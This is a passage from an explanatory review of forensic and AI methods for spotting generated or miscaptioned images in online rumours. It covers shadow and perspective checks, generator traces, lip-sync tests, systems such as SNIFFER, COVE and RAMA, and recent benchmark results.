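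v = (Σᵢ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ

Here pᵢ is any point on line i, and nᵢ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to that line. It is best to fit v to the undisputed objects first. Including the car's line moves v to about (816, 513), which is between 14 and 75 pixels from each of the four lines. This spreads the error over all the objects, so the car no longer stands out.

Farid cautions that the test applies only to areas that clearly share a light, because indoor scenes often have more than one lamp. The analyst must also correct lens distortion before drawing the lines. When the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture or below it, which looks odd but is not evidence of forgery.

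It can also be hard to tell which point on an object cast a given point of its shadow. The analyst can then mark a wedge that starts at the shadow point and covers the whole object, and the light must lie somewhere in that wedge. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) uses linear programming, a standard method for testing whether a set of straight-line limits can all be met, to check whether any point lies in every wedge. If no point does, the shadows are inconsistent.

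Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the real scene, so in a photograph they must meet at one point. A camera places a point (X, Y, Z) at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the image, where Z is the point's distance from the camera and f is the focal length, so objects look smaller as Z grows. If f is 1,000 pixels, rails two metres apart are 200 pixels apart in the image at a distance of ten metres and 20 pixels apart at a hundred metres. The rails and all lines parallel to them converge at the same vanishing point.

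Image generators can break these rules because most learn what pictures look like without modelling a three-dimensional scene. In 2022, Farid tested DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, with 25 pictures for each test. In pictures of kitchens, the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the counter tops did not fit the same perspective. No picture of cubes on a sunny pavement had shadows consistent with a single sun. The reflections of toy dinosaurs were plainly wrong in all but three pictures.

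*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) extended the idea to several generators. It used generated pictures selected because they had fooled simple detectors of pixel patterns. Classifiers given only perspective, straight lines, or the relation between objects and shadows still identified these pictures reliably.

Some errors are visible without calculation. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) shows a runner whose shadow is a thin strip, and three girls whose shadows fall behind them while a tree's shadow falls to its left. Most viewers miss less obvious errors because people are poor at judging the geometry of light.

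Newer detectors try to automate these checks. *ClueAegis* (2026) uses separate models to outline objects and extract their shadows, then checks whether the two match. *GenShield* (2026) gives its model a written checklist that covers light direction, reflections, and contact with the ground.

A detector can pass a test of physical consistency without assessing the physics. Researchers often create examples of missing shadows by erasing the shadow from a picture, which leaves a smooth patch. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) lists this risk and similar ones for reflections and highlights. A model trained on such examples may detect the smooth patch instead of the missing shadow, and would then miss a generated picture that never had the shadow.

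Geometric clues, such as shadows, reflections and perspective, survive sharing better than any pixel trace. Compression blurs a shadow's edge by a pixel or two. When the whole picture is resized, stretched or captured in a screenshot, straight lines stay straight, and lines that met at a point still do. But cropping can remove the shadows, and many pictures have no clear shadows, mirrors or parallel lines.

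### Traces of the generator

Many generators build a small grid of values and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a regular pattern. Suppose a generator doubles a row of identical values by spreading each one over three neighbouring pixels, moving two pixels along each time. Every second pixel then receives two contributions and the rest receive one, so a plain grey row becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Training reduces this unevenness but often doesn't remove it. *INSIGHT* (Bagaria, 2025) reviews earlier work that found such checkerboard patterns, along with repeated textures and unusual frequency distributions.

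Analysts measure these patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different widths. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel produces a strong signal in the narrowest waves, where the signal from natural photographs is usually weak. Other detectors compare neighbouring pixels directly.

Another method rebuilds a picture using a diffusion model, a common type of generator that works by removing noise step by step. It then measures how closely the result matches the original. The match tends to be closer when a diffusion model made the original.

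The residual W is useful here too, even without a camera's fingerprint. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes a talk in which Farid examined an AI-generated picture of four captured soldiers. The residual had a star-like pattern that did not match a digital camera's. Farid also found impossible shadows and no coherent vanishing point. His example shows that a generated picture could still contain geometric errors in 2025, but not how common such errors were.

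Shrinking a picture almost always removes the checkerboard. If a platform halves the width by averaging neighbouring pixels, the row 2, 1, 2, 1 becomes 1.5, 1.5. According to Bagaria, recompression, the reduction of colour detail and automatic filtering also weaken such traces. Small changes to a generator can also alter its pattern, so a detector trained on one version may not recognise pictures from the next.

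### Anatomy, lettering and everyday knowledge

The most familiar signs of AI generation are extra fingers and garbled writing. Both occur because a model that learns from appearance has no built-in rule that a hand has five fingers or that a word has a fixed spelling. For *AIGI-Holmes*, a detector that explains its verdicts, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) used small specialised models to find pictures with six kinds of flaw: errors in text, bodies, faces or perspective, and violations of common sense or physical law. One of these pictures shows a smiling man on a pink piggy bank, with more than five fingers on each hand.

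Software can locate the joints of a hand and count the fingers, or read any writing in the picture and check it against a dictionary. These checks are less reliable on pictures that have been shrunk for sharing. Shrinking can hide a generator's mistakes, but it can also make a real photograph look fake by merging fingers or garbling a distant shop sign.

The generators of 2025 no longer produce many of these flaws, at least in faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, examined 100 faces from each of five generators and recorded how often each flaw appeared. The table shows some of the flaws for three of the generators. "GPT-5" means OpenAI's image generator as used through ChatGPT in 2025.

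| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | None seen | None seen |
| Abnormal pupils | None seen | 1–20% | None seen |
| Ear merging with hair | 1–20% | 1–20% | None seen |
| Mismatched earrings, where present | Over 50% | 20–50% | None seen |
| Hair merging with skin | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | None seen | Over 50% | 1–20% |
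| Simplified background | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% |
| Overly perfect, idealised look | None seen | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Even if 100 pictures show no bad teeth, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The estimate for earrings is less certain because only some of the faces wore them.

GPT-5's faces are now recognisable mostly by their style. Untrained people judged single pictures correctly 75% to 82% of the time in the GPT-5 test, compared with 57% to 58% for the much older StyleGAN2. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the polished look, which is easier to notice than a small flaw in the skin. But the real faces in the test came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a retouched press portrait might look just as polished. Users can also ask a generator for a less flattering picture.

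Flaws still appear in more crowded scenes, such as the October 2026 pictures of the elderly couple in Paris and the girl with the misspelled placard. We know about these pictures because fact-checkers examined them, so they can't show how common such errors are now. Correct hands and readable writing are no longer evidence that a picture is real.

Pixel-based cues are weakening as well. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported in July that, according to Farid, deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created. In 2022 he had already suggested that generators might eventually learn perspective too.

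Some pictures have no visible flaw but show something that could not have happened. Henk van Ess recommends that journalists check whether the weather and shadows fit the claimed time, whether the signs and street layout fit the place, and whether the devices fit the period (Poynter, 2026). The bollard in the picture of the Paris couple is one such clue, because its type is unusual in that city. These clues survive compression as long as the object remains recognisable.

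Judging a picture by whether its scene is plausible depends on the examiner's knowledge, and a model may apply that knowledge wrongly. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where their system calls a picture of a lit candle in a glass jar fake because a flame in a sealed jar would run out of oxygen. That argument holds only if the jar is sealed, and candles in open jars are common. A real picture can also show a strange scene, and a fake one can show an ordinary scene.

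### Video

A generated video may be inconsistent from one frame to the next. Objects may change shape, disappear or merge, especially after something has briefly hidden them. For example, a coat may lose a button, or the wording on a sign may change, when someone walks past. Software that swaps faces frame by frame can also leave a flicker along the jaw.

To measure flicker, software estimates how each part of the picture moved between two frames, shifts the earlier frame to match and subtracts it from the later one. In real footage, this leaves noise and the areas that the movement uncovered. A cheek that keeps changing after this correction is suspicious. Video compression interferes because it stores most frames as differences from their neighbours and discards small changes. Compression when a clip is shared can therefore smooth out real flicker and add blocky changes.

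Another check is to compare a video's sound with the speaker's lips. Speakers close their lips for M, B and P, usually for about a tenth of a second, which is two or three frames at 25 frames a second. If the lips stay open when the soundtrack contains a B, someone may have replaced the voice or altered the mouth. Automatic systems convert short stretches of sound and mouth movement into lists of numbers and compare them at different delays. In genuine speech, the two match best when the delay is close to zero.

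A constant delay between lips and sound usually means only that the sound shifted when someone re-encoded the video, and a dubbed interview has mismatched lips and sound without being a deepfake. Heavy compression blurs the mouth, and a lower frame rate may miss the moment the lips close. Mismatched lips and sound are also a weaker cue now for fully generated clips, because recent tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 produce the sound together with the picture, but the cue remains useful when someone adds a cloned voice to real footage.

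### Joining the traces to the words

Traces of forgery concern only the picture, but a rumour detector has to judge the whole post. Li and Sun's *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features*, published in January 2026, describes a system that combines these traces with the post's words and evidence from the web. The system labels a post as a rumour (meaning a false one), a non-rumour or unverified.

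The system processes the text with BERT and the picture with ResNet34, a standard image network. A separate branch looks for forgery. It applies a Fourier transform to each colour channel of the picture and keeps the strength of each wave, M(u, v), on a compressed scale:

X(u, v) = ln(1 + M(u, v))

The logarithm stops a few very strong waves from dominating. The branch then deletes the broad waves, which mostly describe the overall scene, and passes the rest through a small neural network that returns a list of numbers called the forgery features.

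The web evidence consists of up to five texts and five pictures for each post. The texts are titles and summaries of pages found by searching for the post's words, and the pictures come mainly from a reverse image search. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the items most relevant to the post. The system then mixes the post's own features with the evidence:

h = α × h(post) + (1 − α) × h(evidence)

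The model calculates a number α between 0 and 1 for each post, so evidence can count heavily for one post and little for another. A similar step mixes the text with the picture. The forgery features are added only after that, and a small classifier then produces the label.

During training, another model, BLIP, writes a short description of each picture. Li and Sun train the system to bring a post's words close to both the picture and its description, but only for non-rumours, because a rumour's words and picture may not belong together.

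The test of the system used MR2, a collection of Weibo and Twitter posts with web evidence already attached. Each score is the average of the accuracy on the three labels.

| System | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without forgery features | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Without web evidence | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Without the mixing steps | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Without BLIP descriptions | 93.1% | 92.4% |
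| DEETSA, an earlier system with web evidence | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| DEDA, a text-only system | 88.6% | 88.8% |

The lead over DEETSA on Twitter is 0.3 points, which could come from chance differences between training runs. The text-only system's score of almost 89% suggests that many MR2 posts can be classified from their text alone.

The forgery features mainly helped the system catch rumours. On Twitter, they raised the share of rumours it caught from 77.5% to 91.5%, but the share it labelled correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.5% for non-rumours and from 97.2% to 95.4% for unverified posts. The share of its rumour verdicts that were right also fell, from 93.5% to 85.5%, so the system caught more rumours partly because it used that label more often. The features still improved F1 on Twitter for all three labels, and most for rumours, from 84.8% to 88.4%. F1 combines the share of a label's posts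 that the system caught with the share of its verdicts for that label that were right.

Li and Sun conclude that finding forged pictures is important for detecting rumours. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because MR2 records whether posts are true or false, but not whether their pictures were altered. A Fourier transform also picks up the effects of resizing and repeated compression, so if the pictures in false posts had been reshared more often than others, the branch that uses it could have learned to recognise resharing. Li and Sun did not test this possibility or try recompressed copies of the same pictures.

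## How can a system tell that a genuine picture has a false caption?

A perfect forensic tool would correctly classify the video of looters in Los Angeles as unaltered camera footage, even though its caption falsely places the looters in France. To detect the false caption, a system has to work out what the video really shows and compare that with the claim. A clean forensic result can even do harm if readers think "authentic" applies to the caption too.

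### What a caption can get wrong

For each miscaptioned image, Dufour and colleagues asked their raters which fact about the image the claim had misstated. There were four main kinds:

- **Date.** The caption gives the wrong time, as when people shared the Paris video from 2022 as new.
- **Place.** The caption gives the wrong location. Floods struck Nepal on 26 August 2026, and Nicholas, in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, found Facebook users sharing clips of floods in other countries as if they came from Nepal.
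- **Identity.** The caption names the wrong person or object. Full Fact's *Old video of Alaskan glacier* (2026) examined helicopter footage of a glacier in Alaska that people had shared as the glacier behind the Nepal flood.
- **Circumstance.** The caption misdescribes what is happening. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Nepal Flood Rescue Of People Trapped In Mud* (2026) found that the supposed flood victims were workers escaping from a collapsed mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2023.

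A caption can be wrong in several ways at once. The mine video also had a false date and place, and the caption on the clip of "looted" French goods was wrong about both the country and what the sellers were doing (Full Fact, *Video shows street vendors in Spain*, 2026).

About 40% of the miscaptioned images fitted none of the categories. Dufour and colleagues attribute this to their strict criteria and to the wide range of things that count as context. For example, a caption can be false about who made an image without misstating what it shows. The researchers left such cases unsorted mainly to keep the raters' task manageable. Many false captions also only imply their claim, so a program that checks the stated date and place may find nothing to check.

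### Comparing the picture with the caption

The simplest automatic method measures how well a picture and its caption fit together. CLIP, the OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and text to give matching pairs similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

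The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. CLIP's lists contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, so this simplified example uses three invented numbers that stand for water, buildings and people celebrating. The caption "Flood in Aldmere last night" becomes (4, 3, 0).

| Photograph | Its numbers | Similarity to the caption |
|---|---|---|
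| The Aldmere flood | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 |
| A flood in Brackwell in 2019 | (8, 6, 1) | 0.995 |
| A birthday party in Aldmere | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 |

Ai and colleagues define the mismatch between a picture and its text as 1 minus their similarity. The party photograph has a mismatch of 0.64, and a detector would rightly reject it. The old flood photograph has a mismatch of 0.005, lower than the true photograph's 0.04, so any threshold that rejected the old flood would reject the true photograph too. The three numbers don't record the town or the year. CLIP's much longer lists can capture a famous landmark, but two ordinary flooded streets look much the same. People choosing a picture to support a false claim will naturally pick one that fits it.

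Mismatches made at random are far easier to detect. In a test by Luo and colleagues, CLIP picked a news caption's own photograph out of five 97% of the time when the other four were random. To make NewsCLIPpings harder, they used software that looked for wrong photographs in four ways: by similarity to the caption, by similarity between the two photographs' captions, by finding the same person in another setting, and by finding the same type of scene. The true and the wrong photograph had to be at least 30 days apart. For the caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant, the first method found a photograph of a flood in New York, presumably because it suited the word "tsunami".

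The team then discarded easy cases until CLIP, given a caption and both photographs, chose the right one only half the time. Luo and colleagues also showed 200 of the pairs to online workers and told them not to use a search engine. The workers accepted 96% of the true pairs but recognised only 35% of the false ones.

Later systems scored close to 90% on NewsCLIPpings by adding evidence from the web. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, tested how much of that success required any real checking. They searched the web for pictures using the caption and for text using the picture, and kept the closest result of each search. With the original picture and caption, that made four items and six pairwise similarities. A small standard classifier given only these six numbers scored 90.0%, against 88.4% for SNIFFER, a much more elaborate system. A similar classifier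 still did well after training on 710 pairs, 1% of the training data, so the pattern it learned must be simple.

A detector using only the similarity between picture and caption scored 80.7%. Similarity may still have worked despite the filtering because Luo and colleagues filtered with a small version of CLIP, while Papadopoulos and colleagues used a larger one, which probably recognises more.

On VERITE, the simple classifier scored 51% at separating genuine pictures with false captions from those with true captions, about the same as guessing. It caught only 12% of the false captions.

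| Median similarity | NewsCLIPpings, true pairs | NewsCLIPpings, false pairs | VERITE, true pairs | VERITE, false captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Picture and closest picture found | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Caption and closest text found | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

On NewsCLIPpings, all three similarities are clearly higher for true pairs. The true pairs come from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, so a search often finds the original article with the same picture and nearly the same words. The classifier could score well by checking whether a pair looked like something already on a well-known news site.

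On VERITE, the first two similarities hardly differ between true and false captions, and the third is higher for the false ones. This is probably because a false caption that has spread widely appears beside the same picture on many pages. Searching with the picture then returns copies of the rumour, and a system that treats similar text as support will count those copies as evidence that the caption is true.

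### Looking for the picture's past

Fact-checkers usually start from the picture. They submit it to a reverse image search, which returns pages that contain the same picture or part of it. Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checks on images often mention such a search and that nearly all the searches mentioned had succeeded. The success rate is probably inflated, because fact-checkers tend to leave out searches that found nothing.

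The most useful result is often the earliest dated copy. A picture that was online before an event cannot show that event, whatever its caption says. One video from the Nepal floods, of an elephant rescuing a man from the water, shows how the check works:

1. **Split the claim into parts.** Posts claimed that an elephant had rescued a man, that this happened in Nepal, and that it happened during the flood of 26 August 2026.
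2. **Search for earlier copies.** For a video, a checker searches with still frames. Full Fact's *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week's flood* (2026) reports that people had shared the clip several weeks before the flood.
3. **Compare the dates.** The clip is older than the flood, so the caption is false. The checker can conclude this without knowing where the rescue took place.
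4. **Find the true place and time.** Lead Stories' *Video Of Elephant Rescuing Man Does NOT Show Nepal Floods* (2026) traced the clip to India, where someone had filmed it more than two weeks before the flood.
5. **Compare each part with the findings.** The elephant did rescue a man. The place and date in the caption are wrong.

The verdict is therefore that the video is authentic and its caption false, while the flood in Nepal was real.

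Comparing dates can refute a caption only if a copy of the picture is older than the claimed event. Lead Stories' *Photo Is NOT From World Trade Center On 9/11* (2026) examined a photograph that people had shared as showing a person falling from the towers in 2001. It shows a fire at the Lahore Development Authority building in Pakistan on 9 May 2013. Every copy is more recent than the attack in New York, but the same would be true of a genuine photograph of the attack that someone had kept private for twelve years. To refute the caption, a checker has to identify the real event.

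If a reliable outlet published the picture first, its report can give the date, place and circumstances, as Reuters's 2023 report did for the mine video. When a search finds no such source, a checker has to compare clues in the picture, such as shop signs, landmarks, uniforms and the weather, with maps and records.

### SNIFFER, COVE and RAMA

Three research systems automate parts of this work. For *SNIFFER*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) adapted the vision-language model InstructBLIP to news pictures. InstructBLIP originally described people as "man" or "woman" far more often than by name, so the team first trained it on news photographs with their captions. They then trained it on 35,536 pictures with false captions, each with a short explanation of the mismatch, and on as many pictures with true captions. GPT-4 wrote the explanations by comparing each false caption with the picture's real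 one, without access to the picture.

SNIFFER makes two checks. In the internal check, the model looks for conflicts between the caption and the picture, using a Google tool that identifies people and objects. In the external check, a language model compares the caption with text from pages that a reverse image search found. The language model then combines both results into a verdict with reasons. For a caption about the British politician Nick Clegg, the internal check recognised the tennis player Tim Henman in the picture, and the external check found pages about the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha.

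SNIFFER scored 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings, and the untrained InstructBLIP scored 47.4%. The internal check alone reached 88.2%, so the web evidence added only 0.2 points, partly because fewer than 60% of the pairs had any. The external check alone caught 93% of the false pairs but accepted only 76% of the true ones, partly because a search doesn't always find support for a true caption. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study of users in three countries, built its chatbot on the same two checks.

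Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, reversed the order of work. Their system first tries to establish the picture's true context and only then considers whether the caption fits. It collects three kinds of evidence:

- captions and titles from web pages that contain the picture or a close match;
- Wikipedia entries whose names or pictures resemble it;
- descriptions of the whole picture and of the objects in it, which a vision-language model writes.

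A language model, Llama 3, then answers one question about each of seven items: the picture's source, date, place, people, objects and event, and the reason someone took it. It can answer "Unknown". If the date is missing but the place and event are known, the system writes further questions and looks for answers in Wikipedia, where an entry on a flood in a named town, for instance, may give the year. Finally, Llama 3 or a smaller trained model compares the caption with the completed list.

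COVE scored 87% to 88% on NewsCLIPpings, no better than SNIFFER. Tonglet and colleagues also tested it on 5Pils-OOC, a set of 624 pictures that three fact-checking organisations investigated, most of them set in East Africa and South Asia. Each picture appears once with the false caption the fact-checkers exposed and once with a true caption GPT-4 wrote from their findings, so guessing would score 50%. The table also includes AITR, a larger network that Papadopoulos and colleagues built around their similarities.

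| System | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy on 5Pils-OOC | False captions flagged | True captions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
| COVE, with the trained model | 87.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 52.4% |
| COVE, with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| COVE, with Llama 3 and the true context supplied | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 0.3% |

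The last two columns refer to 5Pils-OOC. SNIFFER accepted most captions, true or false, and COVE with Llama 3 rejected most of them. COVE was the most accurate of the systems that had to find the context themselves, but it wrongly flagged two in three true captions, so no platform could use it to label posts automatically.

The bottom row shows that comparing a caption with known facts is fairly easy, even for a 2024 model, and that the hard part is finding the facts. When Tonglet and colleagues gave Llama 3 the picture's true context, it caught 92% of the false captions and almost never flagged a true one. The 92% is more informative, because GPT-4 had written the true captions from that same context, which nearly guaranteed that they would pass. In a sample of COVE's errors on 5Pils-OOC, 57% came from wrong context items, 37% from missing ones, and about 1% from Llama 3's mistakes in the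 final comparison.

Tonglet and colleagues also tested COVE without the most useful clue, the publication dates of web pages. To give every system the same evidence, they supplied only page titles for 5Pils-OOC, so COVE could not look for the earliest dated copy. It scored 7 out of 100 for dates, compared with 41.5 on NewsCLIPpings. This score falls as the answer gets further from the true year. A version that used publication dates would probably do better, but the team did not test one in this comparison.

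*RAMA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the event instead of the picture. A language model turns the caption into a web search and writes a short summary of the ten best results. Three vision-language judges then each assess whether the picture, caption and summary agree, and the majority decides. Two judges use the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with different instructions, and the third uses InternVL3. One judge may answer "unknown", which counts as a vote for "false".

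RAMA scored 91.0% on 1,000 pictures from a public contest. Web evidence raised its three judges' separate scores from 76.1%, 83.3% and 86.7% to 81.5%, 89.1% and 90.0%. In one case, the evidence prevented a false alarm. A photograph of a Dutch metro train resting on a sculpture of a whale's tail looks like an obvious fake. The search found reports from the BBC and others that a train had overrun the end of the line in Spijkenisse and landed on it.

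In another case, RAMA rejected a claim that the actor Will Smith and his son had died in a car crash, after finding articles about the hoax. The picture hardly mattered, and a text-only system with web access could have reached the same verdict. The case also shows a weakness in testing on old rumours, because fact-checkers had already published the answer. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn of "leaked evidence" in such tests.

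The contest's public set may also be unusually easy. A rival system scored 93.0% on it but 65.5% on a set that the organisers had kept private. Yang and colleagues expect RAMA to perform better on unfamiliar posts because it relies on evidence from the web, but they tested it only on the public set.

RAMA searches with the caption's words, so it has the same gap as a text-only system with a search engine. It could confirm that Aldmere flooded, but it could not detect that the photograph came from Brackwell unless the reports described the street in detail. SNIFFER and COVE could find earlier copies of the Brackwell photograph if someone had published it.

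### New pictures and new events

A search for earlier copies of a picture finds nothing if the picture has never been online before. Someone in Brackwell might have photographed the 2019 flood, kept the picture on a phone and posted it only now, with a caption saying it shows Aldmere. The search would also find nothing for a photograph that really was taken in Aldmere last night.

Of the 100 invented flood posts, 40 show the real flood and 60 show other floods. Suppose a search finds older copies of the pictures in 45 of those 60. A system that labels those 45 posts false and the rest true is right about 85 posts, compared with 60 for the best text-only rule. But 15 of the 55 posts it labels true are false. The accurate label for those 55 is "no earlier copy found", which is a weaker claim than "true".

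A system that treats missing evidence as a sign of falsehood makes the opposite mistake. In this example it would label all 100 posts false, including the 40 genuine ones. SNIFFER's external check tended to make this mistake when used alone, and RAMA's rule for "unknown" also tends to. Yang and colleagues suggest that a real service could send uncertain cases to a person.

COVE's results without web captions give a rough idea of how such a system handles an unpublished picture. On a sample of NewsCLIPpings, removing the web captions lowered accuracy from 88% to 78%, the date score from 48 to 10 and the place score from 56 to 15. Accuracy fell less because many wrong pictures in NewsCLIPpings show the wrong people or objects. A system can detect that kind of mismatch without a search, but it can't detect a photograph of the wrong flood this way.

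A very recent event makes the search harder only if the picture is also new. Earlier copies of an old picture are already online, so a system could have rejected the elephant clip within seconds of someone first posting it as a scene from Nepal. RAMA takes about 3.5 seconds per post, so computing time is not the obstacle. If both the event and the picture are new, a system has no earlier copy to find and few reports to compare, and the first pages it retrieves may repeat the rumour. A search on the evening of the Paris riots would probably have found many people repeating the story of the elderly couple, but not the statements from prosecutors and the emergency services, which came later.

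### When the earlier caption is wrong

Tonglet and colleagues acknowledge that some of the captions COVE retrieves may themselves be misinformation. One of COVE's shortcuts makes this problem worse. If a caption exactly matches one that a reverse image search finds with the picture, the system labels it accurate without further checks. This works for newspaper captions, but a rumour that people have copied word for word could also pass. The rule caused none of the errors in the 5Pils-OOC sample, perhaps because the evidence there consisted of page titles, which rarely match a caption exactly.

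Counting the pages that carry a caption doesn't solve this, because ten sites that copied it from one another provide only one piece of evidence, and a widely shared falsehood will have more copies than its correction. Tonglet and colleagues tried keeping only evidence from a list of reliable sites, which slightly reduced COVE's performance. Such a list would exclude many copied rumours, but also the local sites and personal accounts where a picture often first appears.

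An old page's date can show that a caption is false even when the page describes the picture wrongly. Suppose a page from 2019 wrongly places the Brackwell photograph in a third town. A system that trusted the page would get the location wrong, but it could still conclude that the photograph doesn't show last night's flood in Aldmere. The page's date has to be correct, and a publisher can add a new picture to an old article, so an archived copy from the time is better evidence than the printed date.

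## How well do detectors that see pictures work on real rumours?

In the newest test on pictures that had circulated online, the best of 24 systems caught 60% of the pictures that AI had made or altered and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the genuine ones. Most of the others did much worse. The test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), gave the systems only an image file, without web access.

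The team looked for fakes by following news events and false claims across news sites, fact-checks and social media. Reviewers accepted a picture as fake only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as its maker's admission, the original photograph or a fact-checker's report of a watermark. The team collected 600 fakes this way, without using a detector to choose them. They added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects, nearly 90% of them from five news sites.

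| Systems | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten synthetic-image detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six vision-language models trained to find forgeries, average | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general vision-language models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Best single system, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The set contains only fakes that have been exposed, and those that haven't may be harder to spot. The models' training data may also have included fact-checks of some of these pictures. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues ran the general models with step-by-step reasoning off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

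General models can use knowledge about the world to detect fabricated pictures. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake, citing among its reasons that the real sign had survived the fires of January 2025. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right for a hillside fire. Knowledge about the world helps with events that journalists have already covered, but much less with one from an hour ago.

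The general models caught some fakes by reading labels. For 126 of the fakes, the team had both the post as it appeared online and a version cropped to the picture, which the main table uses. Cropping lowered the share of fakes that the general models caught by 12.8 points on average, and by nearly 45 points on the 12 posts where it removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a fake train scene because of the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the same scene without the watermark. Anyone who wants to deceive people can crop out such labels too.

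Small edits were even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edited pictures, and a system passed the test only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original. Gemini-3.8-Flash passed on 8 of the 20 pairs and GPT-5.6-sol passed on one. All 24 systems failed on a pair in which someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the edited picture as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

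Of the 600 fakes, 222 fooled at least 18 of the 24 systems into answering "real". These included a photograph of Australian ministers with luxury clothing added, which fooled 22, and a view of a Mumbai flyover with a bus pasted in, which fooled 20.

These results are far below detectors' scores on older test sets. Yu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine pictures accepted. Guessing scores 50%. Their own detector, PE-518, averaged 95% across eight other test sets and 60.6% on WildAIGC-Bench. The 95% is slightly inflated because PE-518 had learned from the training portion of one of the eight. On at least one of the others, Chameleon, detectors can take a shortcut by using information stored with the file, according to *Déjà VAE* (2026).

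### Detectors fall behind new generators

Chrysidis and colleagues used CONVEX, their collection of posts from X, to measure how detection changed over time. They took all 10,866 pictures that the collection labels as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025. For each year they added the same number of miscaptioned pictures to serve as the genuine ones, for a total of about 21,700. They tested every system as released, without further training.

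| System | Type | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Synthetic-image detector | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Synthetic-image detector | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | Synthetic-image detector | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language model | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language model | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
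| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language model | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. Gemma 3 may have had an advantage because it had helped to label the collection. If it wrongly labelled a photograph as an AI picture, it would probably make the same mistake in the test and be marked correct.

All six systems caught a smaller share of AI pictures over time. Between early 2023 and late 2025, that share fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE, from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, from 82.2% to 62.2% for Gemma 3 and from 61.1% to 45.7% for Grok. False positive rates barely changed. By late 2025, RINE was flagging about 39% of AI pictures and roughly 30% of genuine ones, so a flag from it was very weak evidence that a picture was AI-generated.

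The most likely cause is that newer generators leave different or fainter traces. A test in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) supports this. B-Free scored 100 on pictures from the old Stable Diffusion 1.3 but 62.9 on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and RINE's score fell from 90.3 to 23.8. Retraining raised the GPT-Image-2 scores to 74.7 for B-Free and 64.0 for RINE. Developers can therefore partly catch up, but they first need examples from each new generator, and rumours with its pictures may already be circulating by then.

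### What a flag is worth

A detector with a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 15% may or may not be useful, depending on the base rate, which is the share of the pictures it checks that are fake.

Suppose GPT-5-mini checks 10,000 posts with pictures, and 5% of the pictures are AI-generated. Of the 500 AI pictures, it flags 55%, which is 275. Of the 9,500 genuine ones, it wrongly flags 15.06%, which is about 1,431. That makes 1,706 flags, and only 275 of them, or about 16%, are right. In general, if p is the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate:

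share of flags that are right = pT ÷ [pT + (1 − p)F]

At the other five systems' rates, between 8% and 12% of flags would be right. In the CONVEX test itself, 79% of GPT-5-mini's flags were right, but half of the pictures were AI-generated.

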